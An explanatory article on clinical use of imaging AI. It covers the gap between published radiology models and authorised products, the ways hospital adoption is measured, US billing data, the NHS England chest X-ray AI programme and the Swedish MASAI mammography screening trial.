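Many papers never lead to a product, and companies sell many products that have few or no published papers. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found 535 deep learning studies in radiology from 2015 to 2019, with the annual number rising from 14 to 237. Only one tested its model prospectively in real-world use. If each of the 173 European products had come from a different one of these studies, 362 studies would still not have led to a product on that market. The true number is probably higher, because some companies developed their models privately and published afterwards, if at all.

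Dividing the number of products by the number of papers would not give a valid success rate, because one product can combine several models, several papers can describe versions of one model, and a product can use a paper's method without using its weights.

To calculate how often published models become authorised products, someone would have to trace the products back to the models they came from. Neither of the two European reviews did this, and such a study may not exist. Their method would also tend to miss the connection, because Antonissen and colleagues searched for company and product names and counted a paper only if its methods or results mentioned one. An academic paper published before the company was founded or the product named would usually fail that test. Researchers could do better by matching the names on early papers with the founders and patent holders of later companies,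 then asking the companies what they had kept from the published models. Some would refuse to answer, particularly if the licence on the original data was doubtful.

At least three of the ten prize-winning entries in the 2017 Kaggle lung cancer contest came from companies or their staff: Aidence finished third, Therapixel fifth and Owkin tenth. All three companies existed before the contest, so none was founded on its winning model. Therapixel became better known for a product for analysing mammograms. Aidence continued to work on lung imaging, and *A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists its Veye Lung Nodule among 14 certified class IIb products on the European market.

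Veye finds and measures nodules, while the contest was about predicting cancer. Some of the same work may have gone into Veye and the contest entry, but how much is unclear from the entry alone. Like the other winners, Aidence had to publish its code, so a hospital can download the contest entry for free. However, that model dates from 2017 and has no stated clinical use and no manufacturer responsible for it.

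## How much imaging AI hospitals use

Counts of authorised devices don't measure how many patients' scans the software reads. Hospitals rarely publish their usage logs, and studies of "adoption" count quite different things.

### One hospital, six answers

After a regulator authorises a product, the remaining steps happen separately at each hospital. The hospital buys the product when it signs a contract, and the product is installed when it can receive a scan from the hospital's systems and return a result. The hospital uses it on some patients once clinicians see results for people in their care. Use is routine when the software processes nearly every suitable scan and clinicians look at the results as part of their normal work.

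Suppose a hospital buys software that flags bleeds on head CTs. The hospital takes 8,000 head CTs a year on three scanners, but its IT staff have connected the software only to the emergency department's scanner, which takes 2,000 of them. Five of the hospital's 20 radiologists report the emergency department's scans, and they open the software's result for 500 of those scans.

| Source of the figure | What it records | Result for this hospital |
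|---|---|---|
| The company's customer list | A signed contract | Adopter |
| A survey of hospitals | Any clinical use of AI | Adopter |
| A survey of radiologists | Radiologists who use AI | 25% |
| Insurance claims | Bills with a code for AI | Not an adopter, if this software has no code |
| The software's log | Head CTs processed | 25% |
| The viewer's log | Head CTs with a result that someone opened | 6% |

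All six answers are correct. A hospital may also stay on the customer list after it stops using the software. According to Stogiannos and colleagues, hospitals can withdraw an AI tool at any point because it keeps making mistakes, complicates the work or costs too much to maintain.

### Surveys

Surveys tend to give the highest figures, because one user or one product is often enough for a "yes" answer. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a Dutch survey in which 57% of academic hospitals and 14% of general hospitals used AI clinically. Najjar's review quotes a figure of 30% for radiologists as of 2021.

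Both figures date from 2023 or earlier, and use has almost certainly grown since. They also can't be compared with each other, because a hospital where one radiologist out of 30 uses AI counts fully towards the first kind of figure and hardly at all towards the second. People interested in AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

### American insurance claims

A bill is better evidence than a survey answer because it records a service for a particular patient. American doctors and hospitals bill for each service with a code from a national list, and some of these codes are only for AI. Wu and colleagues found 32 such codes, covering 16 procedures, and searched for them in 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. The patients mostly had private insurance and were under 65.

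The 16 procedures accounted for 91,510 claims, or about eight in every million. Nearly three quarters (67,306) were for software that builds a 3D model of the heart's arteries from a CT scan and calculates how well blood flows through them. The best-known product is HeartFlow. Another 15,097 claims were for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Only four of the 16 procedures had more than 1,000 claims, partly because most of the billing codes were very new. Software that assesses lung nodules on CT had four claims, and software that looks for spinal fractures had one.

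A newer study, *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Liao, 2026), has a clearer denominator. Of 15,994,063 privately insured adults, 8,272 (about one in 1,900) received a service with an AI code between 2018 and 2023. Liao's group also studied Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, and Morton reports the results in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*.

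| Claims study | AI services | Coronary blood flow software |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, private insurance to June 2023 | 91,510 | 74% |
| Liao, private insurance to the end of 2023 | 14,133 | 75% |
| Morton, services that radiologists billed to Medicare to the end of 2023 | 83,392 | 91% of those that Medicare paid for |

Use grew quickly in both newer studies, though from small starting numbers. Services for the privately insured patients rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, and those that radiologists billed to Medicare rose from 1,507 to 53,586. One procedure accounts for most of the total.

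These studies rely on insurance claims, which show fairly well how often doctors use HeartFlow and similar products but miss most imaging AI. A program that reorders a reading list or marks a nodule usually helps with a scan that the insurer already pays for, so it has no billing code of its own. Mammography has a code for computer-aided detection, but it covers programs from the 1990s as well as modern neural networks, so Wu and colleagues left it out. Claims also don't record the use of software that is built into a scanner or provided free in a pilot study.

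Wu and colleagues found at least one AI claim in 71% of zip codes with an academic hospital and in 9% of those without. This fits the Dutch pattern, but the gap may partly reflect patient numbers, because a zip code needed only one claim in five and a half years to be counted. Academic hospitals treat many patients, so they would reach one claim sooner than a small clinic even if both used AI at the same rate.

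Liao reports that 44% of the patients who received an AI service had a preferred provider plan, which lets members choose among many doctors, and 12% had a plan with a tighter network. Without the number of members in each type of plan, these percentages don't show whether patients in the tighter plans were less likely to receive AI.

### Who pays

Payment is probably a major reason for HeartFlow's lead. HeartFlow measures something that radiologists don't otherwise calculate from the scan, so it could get its own billing code. In November 2021, Medicare set a national price of $930.34 for its use in a doctor's office. Most of the other codes in Wu and colleagues' list are temporary ones for new technology. Doctors can put these codes on a bill, but they are mainly meant for collecting evidence of use, and Medicare has no national price for most of them.

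A billing code with a set price doesn't guarantee payment. Of the services that radiologists billed to Medicare from 2018 to 2023, it paid for 47.4%, worth $8 million, and refused claims worth $16.4 million. Medicare paid for about 78% of the services billed from 2019 to 2022 (calculated by subtracting 2018 and 2023 from Morton's totals), but for 32% in 2023, when radiologists billed for more services than in the previous five years combined. The claims data don't include the reasons for refusal, but the researchers attribute the refusals to differing national and local rules.

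All 83,392 services count as use, because the software processed the patient's scan even when the insurer refused the claim. But a hospital that loses money on two scans out of three may not keep using the software for long. TriMed's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the American College of Radiology has convened a group of experts because public and private insurers so often don't pay for imaging AI.

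Some providers charge patients instead. Wu and colleagues describe an American imaging company, RadNet, that offered an AI reading of a mammogram for $60. A hospital can also pay for software out of its own budget if the software saves enough staff time. It is hard to say who would pay for a program that makes radiologists slightly more accurate but no faster.

Payment can also spread a product that doesn't work. According to Wu and colleagues, early studies of computer-aided detection for mammography found up to 20% better detection, but later research on the products approved in the early 2000s found no tangible benefit to women. Doctors could still bill for using them, so a high number of claims is evidence only that a product is used.

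### Chest X-rays in the English NHS

England is a useful comparison because the government supplied the money. In 2023 NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, set up a £21 million fund to bring AI for chest X-rays and chest CT into 66 of the 124 acute trusts, which run general hospitals. The fund came to about £320,000 per trust, and the trusts bought the software through 12 regional imaging networks.

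Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the networks from March to September 2024. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. Two networks did not take part, one because it had joined late and the other because problems with the software left it no time for researchers. The study may therefore make the programme look slightly smoother than it was.

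The plan was to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the software in December. The three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, and the first trusts in the programme started using the software in May 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using it. By June 2025, 43 were using it and 23 (35%) still weren't.

Most of the trusts eventually started using the software. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), produced with the consulting firm KPMG, cites an NHS England official's figures that 64 trusts were using AI by July 2026 and that it supported one in three chest X-rays in England. If those trusts take about half of the country's chest X-rays, the software processes roughly two thirds of the ones they take. Some networks had limited it to certain patients, such as adults or people referred by a family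 doctor, so two thirds would be close to routine use.

This result is much better than the 2024 figures suggested. A study that stopped in November 2024 would have recorded 42 trusts as non-adopters, although most of them adopted later.

### Why it took so long

The networks had to choose a product first. Each received between four and nine bids, which panels of radiologists, radiographers, IT specialists and others scored. Some panel members felt they knew too little about AI to tell the bids apart, and some had more technical documents than they could absorb. The bids also contained little about local conditions. Companies supplied connection diagrams that didn't match the IT systems the network had described. Panel members thought a demonstration on their own systems would have helped.

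The losing companies then caused further delay by sending every network queries, which ranged from polite requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. After choosing a product, a network still had no authority to sign for its trusts. In some networks, one trust signed a contract that the rest agreed to adopt, while in others each trust did its own paperwork. This added several weeks.

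Hospitals had the same problems installing the software as they have had with other platforms. Trusts in the same network often had different image archives, so the supplier had to connect the software separately at each trust. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to move to a single archive, which delayed the installation but should make the next AI product easier to install.

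Each trust also had its own forms for patient safety and data protection, and many wouldn't accept a form in another trust's format. Some of the committees that had to approve the forms seldom met. One trust's safety officer went through the hazard documents during a project meeting, which got them approved faster.

Staff time was short throughout. The early work fell in winter, when hospitals are busiest, and in trusts without a dedicated project manager, people who already had full-time jobs had to do the organising. Training was also hard to manage. One site couldn't restrict the software to trained staff because its imaging system didn't control access for each person, so it kept a written log of who had done the training. A log might work in a radiology department, but the site recognised that it would be much harder to keep in an emergency department, where many more people use the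 system and the staff keep changing.

Very little of this concerns the quality of the AI. The trusts also had funding, a national team to advise them and companies that wanted to sell to them. A hospital that tries to introduce a model on its own has to find substitutes for all three.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, a review led by Wenderott, found only 38 studies of imaging AI in routine care among 13,756 records, and most of them didn't report directly on what had helped or hindered it. Of the 37 themes the reviewers identified, 20 appeared as both a help and a hindrance. The English networks, for example, pooled scarce expertise but added another organisation to every decision.

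### Doubts about the benefit

A slow start matters less if the software doesn't help much. NHS England's fund began paying for wide use of the technology in 2023, while NICE, the government's adviser on health technology, was still asking whether it worked. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays* reports that NICE called for more research on commercial chest X-ray AI that year.

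The best evidence so far comes from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts in which AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays for radiologists to read first. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis didn't fall significantly. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* points out that the trial changed only the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, not the rest of the patient's route to diagnosis.

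A patient with a suspicious X-ray still needs a CT scan and usually other tests. If the wait for those is weeks long, saving 13 hours at the start makes little difference. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports evidence consistent with this from the second phase of the NHS programme's evaluation, in which results were better at trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity. However, results were inconsistent across the trusts studied, and the number of patients called for follow-up rose at some and fell at others after they started using the AI.

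The same evaluation found lower overall costs and a negligible improvement in health compared with the period just before the software arrived, but the trusts' records of what they had spent on introducing it had notable gaps. Staff liked having the AI as a second check. One trust had to stop using its software because the supplier went bankrupt.

Many trusts couldn't measure the AI's effect. The fund released money only after a trust had supplied figures from before it introduced the AI, and seven of the ten networks struggled to provide them quickly because the data were in separate systems. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of 11 networks had submitted these figures when the evaluators checked them for inconsistencies and blank fields.

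The UK government is more confident. In *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, it promises another £20 million to bring the X-ray software to every trust by 2029, and credits the software with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than four million patients. Given the LungIMPACT result, that is more likely the number of patients whose X-rays went through the software than the number shown to have got an answer sooner. The government also compares an average of 4 days for analysing scans with 8 days "for the most complex cases previously", which may not be like for like.

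### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening is the strongest example of imaging AI reaching patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to this routine or to screening with AI. In the AI group, Transpara, a commercial product from ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

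*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload fell by 44.2%. If every examination normally takes two readings, that leaves about 1.12 readings per woman, so roughly one in nine women still had two readers.

Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily good for patients, because some of them might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

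| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but the difference could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, also notes that the fall wasn't statistically significant.

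The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is less independent of the other results than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers that screening found:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers may be ones that radiologists would otherwise have found at a later screening, or ones that would never have needed treatment. The expert panel thinks finding them was mostly a real benefit, because the majority were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next rounds of screening would be a good test of this, because they should find fewer cancers if AI found them early.

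This result is impressive even when interpreted cautiously, and few imaging AI products have a comparable one. Radiologists did a little over half the usual reading and found more cancers, with no more false alarms and no sign that they missed more.

### Why breast screening was different

Accuracy alone doesn't explain Transpara's success. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports an AUROC of 0.928 for a newer version of Transpara on Norwegian screening data. Two other commercial models had scored 0.928 and 0.921 on data from the same programme, and a model built in-house from Norwegian images had scored 0.925. On these figures, Transpara and the in-house model are about equally accurate.

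Mammography screening suits AI unusually well. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes radiologists who each read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, in programmes that are short of radiologists and about to invite more women. Because two people read each mammogram, a programme can drop one reading and still have a radiologist look at every woman's images. The organisation that pays for the software also gets the saving, so it does not have to wait for a billing code.

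Screening also makes it fairly easy to measure whether the AI works. Every woman has the same examination and is due back for another, and interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) provide a check on the normal results. But many NHS trusts couldn't link an X-ray to what happened to the patient afterwards.

Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told Lund University that there is "a rather low bar to get started", because a region only has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. The English trusts would probably disagree. Their chest X-rays can come from a family doctor, a ward or an emergency department, whereas a screening programme handles one type of image for one purpose.

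Lång also said that many Swedish regions had already started to introduce AI in screening, though Lund University doesn't give a number. These regions must have decided before the final results came out in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was reassuring, and a large cut in reading may have been reason enough for regions short of radiologists to begin.

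The product has usually changed by the time the results of a trial like this come out. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. In the Norwegian comparison, version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). The newer version is probably at least as good, but a region that installs it is relying on a trial of the older version.

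### What this says about published models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns commercial products. Wu and colleagues looked for billing codes and matched them to devices on sale, and MASAI tested a company's product. Before bidding for an NHS contract, a supplier had to show that it met medical device, data protection and computer security requirements, which a research group with a public code repository could rarely do.

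The same methods would miss published models that hospitals use. CathEF, the heart model that runs at the Montreal Heart Institute, has no American billing code and won no tender. A survey might find such a model, but only if it covered software the hospital hadn't bought.

Many hospitals can use AI while relying on only a few models. Sixteen companies bid for contracts with the ten English networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied. One company won six contracts, another won three, and the tenth was still undecided. The other 14 companies had won nothing, although all had approved products and staff to install them. If the government meets its target, every trust in England will be using chest X-ray AI by 2029, and nearly all could be using the same two products.
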